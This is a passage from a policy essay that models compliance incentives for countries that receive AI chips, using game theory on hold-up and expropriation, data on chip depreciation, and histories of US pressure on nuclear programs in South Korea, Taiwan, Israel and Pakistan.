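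Raymond Vernon described the same shift in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the "obsolescing bargain." A mining company can insist on low taxes before it chooses a country. Once it has built the mine, it cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes or seize the operation. According to a count cited in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990), 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976.

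Thomas and Worrall turned Vernon's idea into a repeated game much like the one above. A company invests, the government decides whether to confiscate the output, and a confiscation ends investment for good. The government holds back only if the future share it would lose is worth more than what it could seize now. They also mention that a government able to run the project itself, even inefficiently, would be more tempted to seize it, just as a chip client is more tempted when w is high.

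In one of their historical examples, Sri Lanka nationalized the fuel distribution facilities of several Western oil companies in 1962. The next year the United States carried out its threat to cut off aid, under a law written for such cases. With no more aid to lose, the Sri Lankan government nationalized nearly all the rest. A chip client that had been cut off would likewise have no reason to keep forbidden customers off the chips it already had. The fees those customers would pay therefore belong in w, which makes a cut-off a weaker threat than it looks.

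Vernon's pattern holds less well outside mining and oil. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews studies of manufacturing in which foreign companies kept or even increased their bargaining power. In the Mexican car industry, the government was strongest when the companies wanted to enter the market. Later the companies had ties to local suppliers and distributors, and their promises of further technology kept the government dependent on them. A study of India also found that companies with more advanced technology did better over a series of negotiations. Chips look more like a car factory, which needs new models, than a copper mine, which gives a government most of what it needs from the investor.

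### How quickly old chips lose their value

Epoch AI measured the time between a chip's release and its last known use in training one of the ten largest models at the time. For the five newer designs it studied, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. A client that receives chips a year after their release can therefore expect to use them to train frontier models for about three years.

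A fixed stock also becomes a smaller share of the world's capacity as that capacity grows, especially for running AI agents. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, while total computing power grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a data center that is the largest today would have less than a tenth of the computing power of the largest one in two years.

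How long the chips stay useful for anything is much less clear. Large cloud companies write their hardware off over five or six years, but Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks it loses its economic value in about three. SpaceDaily reports that a study by Meta found an annual failure rate of 9%, which would leave a client without replacements with about two-thirds of its chips after four years. However, the blogger Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google has said that some of its eight-year-old chips are still in full use.

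These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a chip that is too old for frontier training can still run finished models profitably for years. The aging of chips therefore mainly restores leverage over clients that want to stay near the frontier.

Suppose, in the example, that all of the 80 a year after a cut-off comes from installed chips and falls by 20% each year, somewhat slower than a five-year write-off implies. The p·q needed to deter the patient client then drops from 0.28 to about 0.05. A p·q of about 0.30 is now enough to deter the impatient client, whom no enforcement could deter before. The decline has less effect on the impatient client because most of the loss comes late. In the first year after the cut-off, its chips are still nearly as good as anyone's.

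Only the part of w that comes from installed stock ages like this. The part that comes from another supplier stays up if that supplier can keep delivering new chips. For now, Huawei supplies too few chips for this to be a serious worry at large scale, and Epoch AI's Venkat Somala thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

### A patron that may change its terms

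So far the client could count on keeping its access if it behaved. Real patrons change governments and policies, and sometimes cut off partners that did nothing wrong. Let s be the probability that a client which complied this year still has its deal next year. The advantage of having a deal now reaches the client only if the deal survives, so each year of waiting reduces its value by d·s instead of d. The compliance condition keeps its form, with d·s in place of d:

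d·s·p·q·(v − c − w)/(1 − d·s) ≥ c + g

For the patient client with w = 80, a 10% chance each year that the patron drops the deal for its own reasons raises the necessary p·q from 0.28 to 0.59. At a 22% chance, d·s is about 0.7, and no enforcement is enough, as with the impatient client in the table. Pitchford and Snyder model a similar risk of breakdown and find that a higher risk reduces investment and the two sides' combined gains.

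A patron that is unpredictable toward compliant clients weakens its threats, though it may look intimidating. For the threats to work, a client has to believe both that cheating will end its access and that complying will preserve it. Officials who use sudden cut-offs to show resolve may strengthen the first belief while weakening the second.

The patron can also keep the deal but demand more of the client, which raises the cost of compliance, c. A higher c makes the deal less valuable and cheating more rewarding. With d = 0.9 and w = 80, raising c from 10 to 15 raises the required p·q from 0.28 to 0.67. At c = 20, the client does no better inside the deal than outside it.

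This is the hold-up problem with the roles reversed. A client is easier to pressure after it has spent billions on buildings, power lines and software for American chips. Tingley analyzes bargaining in which one side expects to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The more the other side cares about the future, the more reason it has to act early, even if doing so harms both sides. For a chip client, acting early could mean paying for a second supplier it doesn't yet need, which raises w and reduces the patron's leverage.

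Patience can both help and hinder cooperation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, separates negotiating an agreement from enforcing it. A long horizon makes enforcement easier because cheating puts more at risk. But it can also make negotiation harder, because both governments will have to live with the terms for longer and so have more reason to hold out for good ones.

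### Delivery in installments

A patron can keep some of its leverage by delivering in installments and checking before each one that the client has kept its promises. In Pitchford and Snyder's solution to the hold-up problem, the seller invests in steps, and the buyer pays after each one because otherwise the seller won't make the next investment. Each investment must be small compared with what is still to come, or the buyer would do better to take it and stop paying.

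The arrangement also fails if both sides know which shipment will be the last. After that shipment the client has nothing more to wait for, so it cheats. The patron expects this and withholds that shipment. The one before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier shipment. A contract for a fixed number of chips over four years has this weakness unless both sides expect another contract to follow.

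As total investment approaches its ceiling, the two sides have less left to lose, so the steps have to shrink. In Pitchford and Snyder's numerical example, the ideal total investment is 1 and the relationship has a 10% chance of breaking down after each step. The first step is 0.20, and the next four together add only 0.29. Yet the two sides achieve 70% of the best possible gain even if the relationship ends after the first step, and 91% if it ends after the fifth.

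Thomas and Worrall reach a seemingly opposite result, in which investment starts low and grows. In their basic model, capital wears out completely each period, so the host always needs more. The company also postpones the host's share of the profits, and as that payment comes closer, the host has more to lose by confiscating, which makes larger investments safe. In Pitchford and Snyder's model, nothing wears out and the buyer's needs are eventually met. Chips fall between the two. Because they age, a client that wants to stay near the frontier will keep needing more, so the patron can keep shipments steady or increase them and still have future shipments to withhold.

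Installments have a practical limit. Pitchford and Snyder assume that the first units are worth the most. In a training cluster, the last units may be worth the most, since a client with a tenth of the chips it needs cannot train the model it planned. It gets little from the early shipments and may have to pay for a half-empty building while it waits for the rest. Installments are easier for data centers that run finished models, where each added chip serves more users.

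### Politics, pride and honest mistakes

The calculation treats the client as one person with one level of patience. A country may expect to need chips for decades while its leader mainly cares about surviving the next two years. Shotts (2015) argues that the usual remedies for hold-up work poorly against governments, partly because politicians have short horizons and states are sovereign. The people who gain from cheating may also differ from those a cut-off would hurt. If a minister's relatives own the data center that rents to a forbidden customer, they receive g while everyone else loses access.

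Pride is hard to put into the formula. A government that gives in to a public ultimatum can look weak at home, which adds to c, and some leaders would accept a real loss to avoid that. Making the same demand privately could lower c. The client also acts on its beliefs about p and q, which may be wrong, so a patron that detects nearly everything but keeps its methods secret deters less than it could.

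The model also leaves out honest mistakes, which are easier to account for. A data center can misread a customer's ownership papers, and an inspector can mistake a broken server for a missing one. If the patron responds to such errors by permanently cutting off access, the effect is the same as if it dropped deals arbitrarily. When w = 80, a 5% yearly chance of losing access this way raises the p·q required for the patient client from 0.28 to 0.42. Warnings and short suspensions would be fairer to an honest client, but at w = 80 the client's alternatives are so good that even the certainty of a three-year suspension would not deter a dishonest one.

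## South Korea and Taiwan: nuclear programs stopped under threat

In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan each faced a hostile neighbor, doubted that the United States would keep protecting them, and secretly worked toward a nuclear weapon. American officials found out and pressed both governments to give up the technology they needed to build one. South Korea canceled its most important purchase about five months after the first American request, though it continued other parts of the program. Taiwan promised to give up the technology in 1976, and American officials were still enforcing that promise in 1988.

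Both programs relied on plutonium, which forms in the fuel of a running reactor. A chemical plant has to dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. Because plutonium can also fuel power stations, a government that buys a reprocessing plant can say it only wants electricity.

### The French reprocessing plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers in South Korea. The decision helped convince President Park Chung-hee that Washington might abandon him, according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Park started a secret weapons program called Project 890. His government signed a memorandum with France's atomic energy commission in October 1974 and a contract for a reprocessing plant with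 the French company SGN in April 1975. American officials calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

A French diplomat confirmed the negotiations to the Americans in November 1974, but they did not ask Seoul to cancel until August 1975. In the meantime, they worked to block South Korea's other routes to a bomb. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, insisted that it first ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. At Washington's request, Canada also ended talks about a research reactor of the type India had used to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Seoul then accepted a US veto over reprocessing fuel from American reactors.

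In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a July 1975 memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, National Security Council staff members Lodal and Elliott wrote that France had no objection to canceling South Korea's reprocessing plant if someone reimbursed the company, which had already spent $4 million. They expected South Korea to put off the plant if it would otherwise lose its power reactors. They were pessimistic about the longer term because South Korea's reasons for wanting a bomb would remain.

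### Five months of refusals

Ambassador Richard Sneider asked the science minister in August, and the acting foreign minister soon afterward, to cancel the plutonium plant. Korean officials replied that the plant was for training and research, and that Japan was buying a much larger one from France without American objection. They offered to let American inspectors in. A State Department official answered that the United States objected to having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all, however good the inspections were. An inspected plant could still have produced plutonium if the government later expelled the inspectors, and it was easier to check that the plant had been cancelled than that it was being used properly.

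Sneider's most specific threat concerned the loan for Kori 2, the second American power reactor South Korea wanted to buy, which was to be financed with credits from the US Export-Import Bank. In September he told the acting foreign minister that Seoul was putting the loan at risk. A State Department telegram reported that a congressman and a senator had already agreed to postpone hearings on it. This made the threat believable, because it didn't depend only on Kissinger's willingness to punish an ally.

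In October the Korean ambassador in Washington conceded that the 20-kilogram figure was "devastating" and that his government might have to cancel, but Seoul refused again. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, gave Kissinger three options: stronger opposition, a moratorium on construction, or accepting the plant while limiting its risks. They suspected that the Koreans were partly bluffing, and on December 2 Kissinger chose stronger opposition. Lord and Miller (1975), in *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*, wrote that if South Korea went ahead, it would lose $249 million in credits for Kori 2 and its nuclear cooperation with the United States could suffer seriously. They also proposed asking Canada to make a parallel request and France to keep delaying the contract.

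Sneider raised the matter with the prime minister on December 8. The next day Assistant Secretary of State Philip Habib pressed one of Park's closest aides, according to the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975). Korean officials began to ask how much nuclear help they would get in return. In a State Department telegram of December 19, Kissinger told Sneider not to negotiate over that help until Seoul promised to cancel the plant. He feared that the Koreans would only defer it while they bargained for more and more help. Kissinger was willing to let Park save face, and Sneider also thought he could stop the program without humiliating Park, according to the American Embassy Seoul's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976).

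It is less clear how far American officials threatened the alliance itself. In his telegram, Kissinger described the two countries' "mutuality of interest" as at risk. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, Sneider warned that the dispute could damage the political and security partnership as well as nuclear cooperation. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon 2011) also reports that the Americans told senior Korean officials directly that the program endangered the alliance. These warnings were more general than the loan threat, which specified a reactor and a sum. No one seems to have told Park which troops would leave or when.

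On January 14 the deputy prime minister told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" toward reversing its position, according to a cable relayed by the State Department (1976). He asked for more time but was also worried about Canada, whose reactor agreement had to be signed by January 26. South Korea canceled the French contract that month. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow," according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

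### What South Korea did next

The weapons program continued for almost a year after the cancellation, and so did American pressure. In May 1976, according to Oberdorfer, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review the entire relationship if Seoul insisted on nuclear weapons. Park suspended Project 890 that December, according to Hayes and Moon, who rely largely on a declassified CIA report from June 1978.

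Threats were only one reason for the suspension. Hayes and Moon give more weight to signs that the United States would defend South Korea after all. In August 1975, Park and Rumsfeld's predecessor, James Schlesinger, had met and agreed that their countries' forces could handle a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. A year later, after North Korean soldiers killed two American soldiers at the border, Washington sent warships and B-52 bombers in a larger show of force than Park had expected. The program's warhead group of about fifty people had also made little progress, and the CIA thought this had made Park more willing to suspend the program.

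By 1978 the CIA found no evidence that South Korea was designing nuclear weapons, stockpiling plutonium or trying to acquire a reprocessing plant. But the former warhead designers were now working on high explosives, which would also help a future bomb program, and the missile engineers had resumed work in September 1977. A few months before that, President Jimmy Carter had ordered a plan to withdraw American nuclear weapons and a division of troops from the country. South Korea had given up its plant and was now losing some of the protection that made it tolerable to go without a bomb. Under the compliance condition, this is a case where the patron changes the terms even though the client behaved well.

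Carter reversed the troop withdrawal in 1979. General Chun Doo-hwan, who took power in a coup, scrapped what remained of the nuclear and missile programs in the early 1980s to win the Reagan administration's support. South Korea told international inspectors in 2004 that its scientists had secretly separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000, both in amounts far too small for a bomb.

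### Taiwan's repeated promise

Taiwan's government began its program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, from Thinking Taiwan, traces the earliest sign that the United States knew of the program to a June 1966 document. Canada had already sold Taiwan a research reactor of the kind India used, an advantage South Korea lacked, but Taiwan still needed a way to separate the plutonium.

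In September 1976, after international inspections had raised suspicions, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo pledged that Taiwan would not develop facilities to reprocess spent fuel (Liao, 2016, *The position of Taiwan's military not to develop nuclear weapons stays*). American officials soon had reason to doubt him, and they secretly confronted Taiwan's government in 1976, 1977 and 1978, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

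In 1977 the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan stop its research reactor, end all work related to reprocessing and hand over its plutonium. Taiwan stopped the reactor but was later able to restart it. SpaceWar's *US Pushed Hard Against Taiwan Nuclear Effort In 1970s* lists uranium enrichment among the activities Washington challenged. A pledge about reprocessing did not clearly rule out enrichment, the other main route to a bomb. Taiwan gave new assurances in 1978.

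The Americans' main lever was civilian nuclear cooperation. Taiwan was building American-designed power reactors that would run on American fuel, and it bought most of its weapons from the United States. It also had few other allies, having lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment (2007) describes the three years of pressure on Chiang as an "incomplete success."

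In 1979 Washington switched its recognition to Beijing, and a year later its defense treaty with Taiwan ended. Taiwan's secret nuclear work continued. David Albright and Andrea Stricker, in *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* (2018), describe its aim as being able to build a bomb within months of an order, so Taiwan's leaders could truthfully say that they had no nuclear weapons and were not building any. But Taiwan plainly broke its 1976 promise when its engineers began work on a small plutonium separation facility in the late 1980s.

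The United States learned about this work from Chang Hsien-yi, a CIA informant who was deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear energy research institute. The CIA took him to the United States in January 1988. Chiang, by then president, died the same month, and American officials confronted his successor, Lee Teng-hui, almost at once. Lee agreed to dismantle the separation facility and shut down the research reactor, this time permanently.

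Taiwan likely took the risk a second time in part because it had lost little when it was first caught. In the 1970s it had to stop the work that Washington discovered and offer new assurances, but it kept its American fuel and weapons. A client that loses only its forbidden project when caught has little reason not to try again. The end of the defense treaty also gave Taiwan more reason to want a bomb, and its leaders could reasonably hope that the Americans would miss a small laboratory project, as they might have done for years without Chang.

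The 1988 settlement was also easier to monitor. Taiwan had previously promised not to misuse the reactor but kept it running, so American officials had to find out what its scientists did with the fuel. Once the reactor was shut down, Taiwan could not make new plutonium there without restarting it, which American officials would probably have noticed.

### Which threat worked?

Political scientists disagree about why clients like these give in. Gene Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), emphasizes military protection. His main case is West Germany, whose leaders wanted at least the option of a nuclear weapon in the 1950s and 1960s. Gerzhoy argues that American guarantees alone could not satisfy these leaders because they could never be sure Washington would honor the guarantees. He thinks they gave up the option because American officials threatened to withdraw military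 support if they kept it. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969. According to Gerzhoy, such a threat works when the client depends heavily on the patron's forces and believes the patron might leave.

In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), Alexander Lanoszka examines West Germany, Japan and South Korea and concludes that American coercion mattered less than other scholars assume. He finds that an alliance can keep a country from starting a nuclear program more easily than it can stop one already under way. Once a program exists, Washington's best means of ending it is the ally's economic and technological dependence on the United States.

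The French contract fits Lanoszka's account better, since American officials threatened the reactor loan far more precisely than they threatened the alliance. The suspension of Project 890 fits Gerzhoy's somewhat better, because by then the Americans were openly questioning the whole relationship. But they were also showing that they would fight for South Korea, so we can't separate the effect of threats from that of reassurance in that episode.

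Carrying out a threat to withdraw protection would also have strengthened Park's motive for building a bomb, because he wanted one out of fear that the Americans would leave. Canceling a reactor loan did not have this drawback, since it did not make North Korea any more dangerous.

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that most of the success of such threats is invisible, because governments that depend on the United States expect sanctions and mostly don't start nuclear programs. The programs that do go ahead belong mainly to countries with little to lose, so the sanctions that are imposed look ineffective. This is the reverse of the bias that Downs and his colleagues saw in treaty compliance rates. South Korea and Taiwan started their programs before American laws made the threat much more credible in the late 1970s, so their leaders could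 still hope that Washington would ignore them. Miller's statistical analysis of 1950 to 2000 supports this account, but it is hard to prove for any one country, since a government that never considers a bomb leaves no record of having been deterred.

Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* compares South Korea with Iran, Pakistan and West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil, and finds that fundamental trends usually influenced decisions about fuel-making more than American diplomacy did. That may be true of a country's desire for a bomb, which in South Korea outlasted the canceled contract. But such trends explain less well why South Korea canceled in January 1976, within weeks of the strongest American warnings.

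### The missing supplier

High dependence predicts the final outcome in both Asian cases, but not how long the clients resisted. South Korea relied on American troops, credits and reactor fuel and still refused the request twice, partly because it had a willing seller.

*The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) argues that Seoul gave up when it realized France would not honor the contract. Between December 10 and 12, 1975, an SGN representative told a Korean official that the French president was holding up approval because he doubted that South Korea's aims were peaceful. Seoul sent new assurances, but the delay continued. Sneider had warned the prime minister only days before, so the timing alone can't show whether the French delay or the American threat mattered more. They probably reinforced each other, since losing the Kori 2 loan would have hurt less if France had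 been ready to supply both the plant and new reactors.

The United States was therefore partly responsible for the shortage of suppliers, though this required concessions. Officials in France wanted President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing to keep exporting nuclear technology, but he also wanted American help with ballistic missiles and an American computer, the CDC 7600, which was one of the most powerful of the time. Choi and Lee think progress in those talks made it easier for him to abandon the Korean deal. Park might have got his plant if France had needed the sale more or wanted less from Washington.

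A patron's treatment of other clients can also weaken its threats. Hayes and Moon report that members of Park's staff compared South Korea with Israel. The United States had continued military aid to Israel despite suspecting it of developing nuclear weapons, so these staff members concluded that Washington would eventually tolerate a South Korean bomb as well.

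## Israel and Pakistan: nuclear promises broken while support continued

The members of Park's staff who pointed to Israel were right. American presidents spent most of the 1960s trying to stop Israel from building nuclear weapons, and in 1969 Richard Nixon decided to accept them. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan kept sending military aid to Pakistan while it enriched uranium far beyond the limit he had set. Both client states had given assurances about their programs. American visitors looked for Israel's breach for years without finding it. American intelligence did find Pakistan's, but the White House did little about it.

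### Kennedy asks for two visits a year

Israel built its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, under a secret 1957 agreement with France. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) reports that the agreement also covered a six-story underground reprocessing plant, which very few people in either country knew about. American officials discovered the reactor in late 1960, and that December a committee of intelligence analysts correctly reported that the project included a plutonium plant. But according to *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024), all known later American assessments treated this as an open question until the late 1960s, and nobody has explained why.

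Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion assured President Kennedy that the Dimona reactor was peaceful and let American scientists visit in 1961 and 1962. The second visit lasted 45 minutes. In April 1963 Kennedy asked for two visits a year with full access. State Department officials had concluded that a yearly visit could miss a whole batch of fuel. A research reactor needs fresh fuel about every two years, but an operator who wants as much weapons plutonium as possible replaces the fuel about every six months.

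Ben-Gurion replied with long letters about the Arab threat and asked for security guarantees, but Kennedy kept returning to the reactor. In June he wrote that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver the letter, so Kennedy sent almost the same text to the next prime minister, Levi Eshkol. Kennedy's blunt warning covered the relationship as a whole and not any particular sale, even though Israel was negotiating to buy American Hawk missiles that spring.

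Eshkol took about seven weeks to answer. He accepted one visit, in late 1963, and said he was confident that the two governments could agree on a schedule later. Under Secretary of State George Ball noticed that this was not a promise of two visits a year, and in effect suggested that Kennedy reply as if it were. Kennedy's reply did not mention the difference. The next year President Johnson reminded Eshkol of an agreement to allow two visits a year, although Eshkol had never made one.

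### What the visitors could see

The Americans arrived in January 1964. Israeli officials told them the reactor had started up three weeks earlier, which made some parts of it inaccessible. (Israel's atomic energy commission now gives July 1963 as the start date.) The visitors stayed about 11 hours and believed they had seen every significant facility. But they wrote that even a more intrusive inspection "would not prove" that Israel was using the site only for peaceful purposes. An official of the US Atomic Energy Commission had warned of this beforehand, because inspectors need the operator's internal records to account for nuclear material, and these visitors would not have them.

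Washington wanted to return that October. Eshkol asked to wait until after Israel's elections in November 1965. American analysts assessing his request calculated that in two years without a visit, Israel could build a reprocessing plant and make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices (Cohen and Burr, 2021, *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses*). Johnson insisted on an earlier visit, and Eshkol chose January 30, 1965.

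The State Department then asked for at least two days on site, access to operating records and the right to take independent measurements. Eshkol refused, saying the Americans had to come as "invited guests," and Washington did not object. The team got ten hours on a Saturday. The Israeli hosts ended the visit in the late afternoon, before the team had been inside all the buildings, and said questions about uranium bought abroad were outside its scope.

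Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit, hiding the underground plant and disguising other parts of the site. Cohen and Burr compare the visitors' reports with what Israel was doing at the time:

| Visit | What the Americans reported | What Israel did that year |
|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | No near-term possibility of a weapons program | Had its reprocessing plant complete |
| 1966 | A "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium | Began producing weapons-grade plutonium |
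| April 1967 | No reprocessing plant existed or was under construction | Assembled two or three nuclear devices on the eve of the June war |

Some officials were more suspicious than the inspectors. Robert Webber, the science attaché in Tel Aviv, thought the inspectors were badly wrong to discount Dimona's military potential. In February 1967, Israeli sources told the embassy that Israel had finished, or would soon finish, a reprocessing plant at Dimona and was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence bureau found some of this plausible and wanted the April inspection team to look into it. It is unclear whether the team saw the bureau's report.

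Detection failed at Dimona partly because Washington had already accepted limited access. American officials knew in 1963 how often they needed to visit, and by early 1965 they had listed the records and measurements they needed, but they accepted less to avoid a confrontation with Eshkol. The reassuring reports also made it easier to accept less the next time. After the 1965 visit, the State Department agreed to postpone the next one until after the Israeli elections, though it still worried that Israel might have concealed a decision to build weapons.

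These visits were close to worthless as evidence that Israel had no weapons program, though they did force it into an expensive deception and give Washington something to tell Egypt's President Nasser, who had spoken of attacking the reactor. Someone checking a foreign data center would have the same problem if its owner chose the day, the rooms and the records.

### The Phantom jets and the understanding of 1969

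American officials handled arms sales to Israel alongside the inspections and sometimes considered linking the two. *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the Jewish Virtual Library's index of documents, lists one from April 18, 1967, on delaying an arms deal until after that month's inspection. The inspection found nothing, so it gave Johnson no reason to withhold the weapons.

The best opportunity came in November 1968, when Assistant Secretary of Defense Paul Warnke negotiated the sale of F-4 Phantom jets with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Warnke tried and failed to make Israel sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return. He also tried to settle the meaning of Israel's repeated promise that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. (Shimon Peres, then deputy defense minister, had improvised the phrase when Kennedy unexpectedly questioned him in 1963.)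 Rabin took "introduce" to mean testing a weapon or publicly acknowledging one, which would have let Israel build an entire arsenal without breaking its promise. Warnke thought that having all the parts of a weapon counted as introducing one. Johnson told Warnke to back off, and each government kept its own interpretation, as Burr and Cohen (2014) recount.

By early 1969 the Pentagon's leaders believed that Israel had a bomb or was very close to one, and they wanted to use the American jets, sold but not yet delivered, as leverage. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard wrote that a failure to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel." The State Department preferred to start with persuasion and threaten Israel only if that failed. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, saw that withholding the jets would give Washington leverage but warned of "enormous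 political pressure" at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*.

Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage. In late July Packard and Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson met Rabin, and Richardson read him a stern statement and asked whether Israel would promise not to possess nuclear weapons. They had nothing to threaten him with, and Rabin gave no answer. That month American scientists made their last visit to Dimona, the eighth since 1961. The Israelis restricted it so tightly that the team could not make a full examination. Some members partly blamed their own government, which they thought was unwilling to back "a real 'inspection' effort," according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006).

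Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on September 26. No written record of their conversation has turned up, but later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test or announce a weapon and that Nixon stopped pressing her. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the treaty. The White House then ended the visits without telling the officials who arranged them, and in June one of those officials was still trying to schedule the next visit.

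So by 1969, detection was no longer the main difficulty. American officials were still unsure whether Israel had assembled a complete weapon, but nearly all the senior ones knew enough to want to act.

### A waiver for Pakistan

In the 1970s Congress tried to leave presidents less room for such decisions. The Symington amendment of 1976 banned aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that set out to enrich uranium for weapons. The Glenn amendment of 1977 did much the same for countries that traded in reprocessing technology or tested a bomb. (Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that splits easily. Power reactors need up to about 5% and bombs about 90%.)

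The Carter administration learned only in 1978 how fast Pakistan was moving toward enrichment, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. In 1979 it suspended aid under the Symington amendment because of Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American weapons to the Afghan insurgents. Reagan persuaded Congress to waive the amendment until the fall of 1987. The Congressional Research Service (2005) puts the resulting military and economic aid at about $600 million a year.

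Congress attached conditions to the waiver, including that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon. The original law had applied as soon as a country began enriching uranium, but a test comes at the end of a weapons program, so under the new terms Pakistan could do almost all the work and still receive aid.

Reagan had tried to set limits earlier. In 1982 he sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that Washington had proof of its secret nuclear efforts. Zia denied knowing about them. Walters reported that if Zia did know, he was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met," according to Dawn. Reagan also warned Zia that aid would end if Pakistan took certain steps, such as assembling a nuclear device.

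By the summer of 1984, American intelligence had found that enrichment would soon give Pakistan the material for a bomb. Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5%, and Washington wanted this in writing. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, describes the argument over how to word the request. The Pentagon wanted to warn of the "gravest impact" if Pakistan broke the limit. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to say plainly that aid would end, because anything vaguer might lead Zia to expect it to continue.

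In his letter of September 12, Reagan wrote that going above 5% would have "the same significance" as the other forbidden steps, but he did not say what Washington would do in response. Zia replied in November that Pakistan had no intention of making a bomb, and didn't mention the 5% limit. U.S. officials considered holding back Sidewinder air-to-air missiles that Pakistan wanted, but in March 1985 the administration told Congress it would supply 500 of them.

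The demand partly followed Ladwig's advice on conditions. Both sides could understand a 5% limit, and American intelligence turned out to be able to check it. But Zia could only guess at the penalty, and after the missile sale he had good reason to expect a small one.

### What officials knew and what presidents certified

In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which applied only to Pakistan. Each year, aid could continue only if the president certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would get one. The Solarz amendment, passed the same year, cut off aid to countries that illegally bought American goods for a bomb, unless the president waived the cutoff.

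A newspaper story in the CIA's files, posted online by The Black Vault, described intelligence reports that Pakistan had enriched uranium to 93.5% by 1986. In July 1987 American agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges. A few weeks later Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90%. Zia laughed off the claim and said the Americans would have to take his word for it.

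The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) shows how the administration handled the case. In November, Secretary of State George Shultz recommended certifying Pakistan at once. Adelman asked Reagan to wait, arguing that a delay would keep pressure on Zia. On December 17, a jury convicted Pervez and Reagan certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Twelve days later, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the buying network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding." In January, Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment and waived it in the same decision.

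The certifications were not necessarily false. The Pressler amendment required the president to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, but it set no limit on uranium enrichment. If Pakistan had the material and the parts but had not assembled them, a president could know that Zia had broken his promise not to enrich above 5% and still sign. The second half of the certification is harder to defend, because Pakistan had come closer to a bomb in every year of aid. But it was a prediction, so nobody could prove it wrong when the president signed it.

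George H. W. Bush signed another certification on October 5, 1989, in his *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, nearly eight months after the last Soviet soldiers had left Afghanistan. By then American officials knew that Pakistan had probably exceeded some of the limits Reagan had set. In October 1990 Bush did not issue the certification, and aid stopped. The United States could no longer deliver 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered, and Pakistan was still waiting for them in June 1995, according to Senator Larry Pressler in the Congressional Record (1995).

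The timing was probably due in large part to Washington no longer needing Pakistan, but the program may also have advanced too far for any president to certify. Pakistani officials later admitted to having finished nuclear cores, the metal parts at the center of a bomb. If Pakistan made them in 1989 or 1990, Bush could have signed the first certification in good faith and been unable to sign the second.

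### Why Washington didn't punish the breaches

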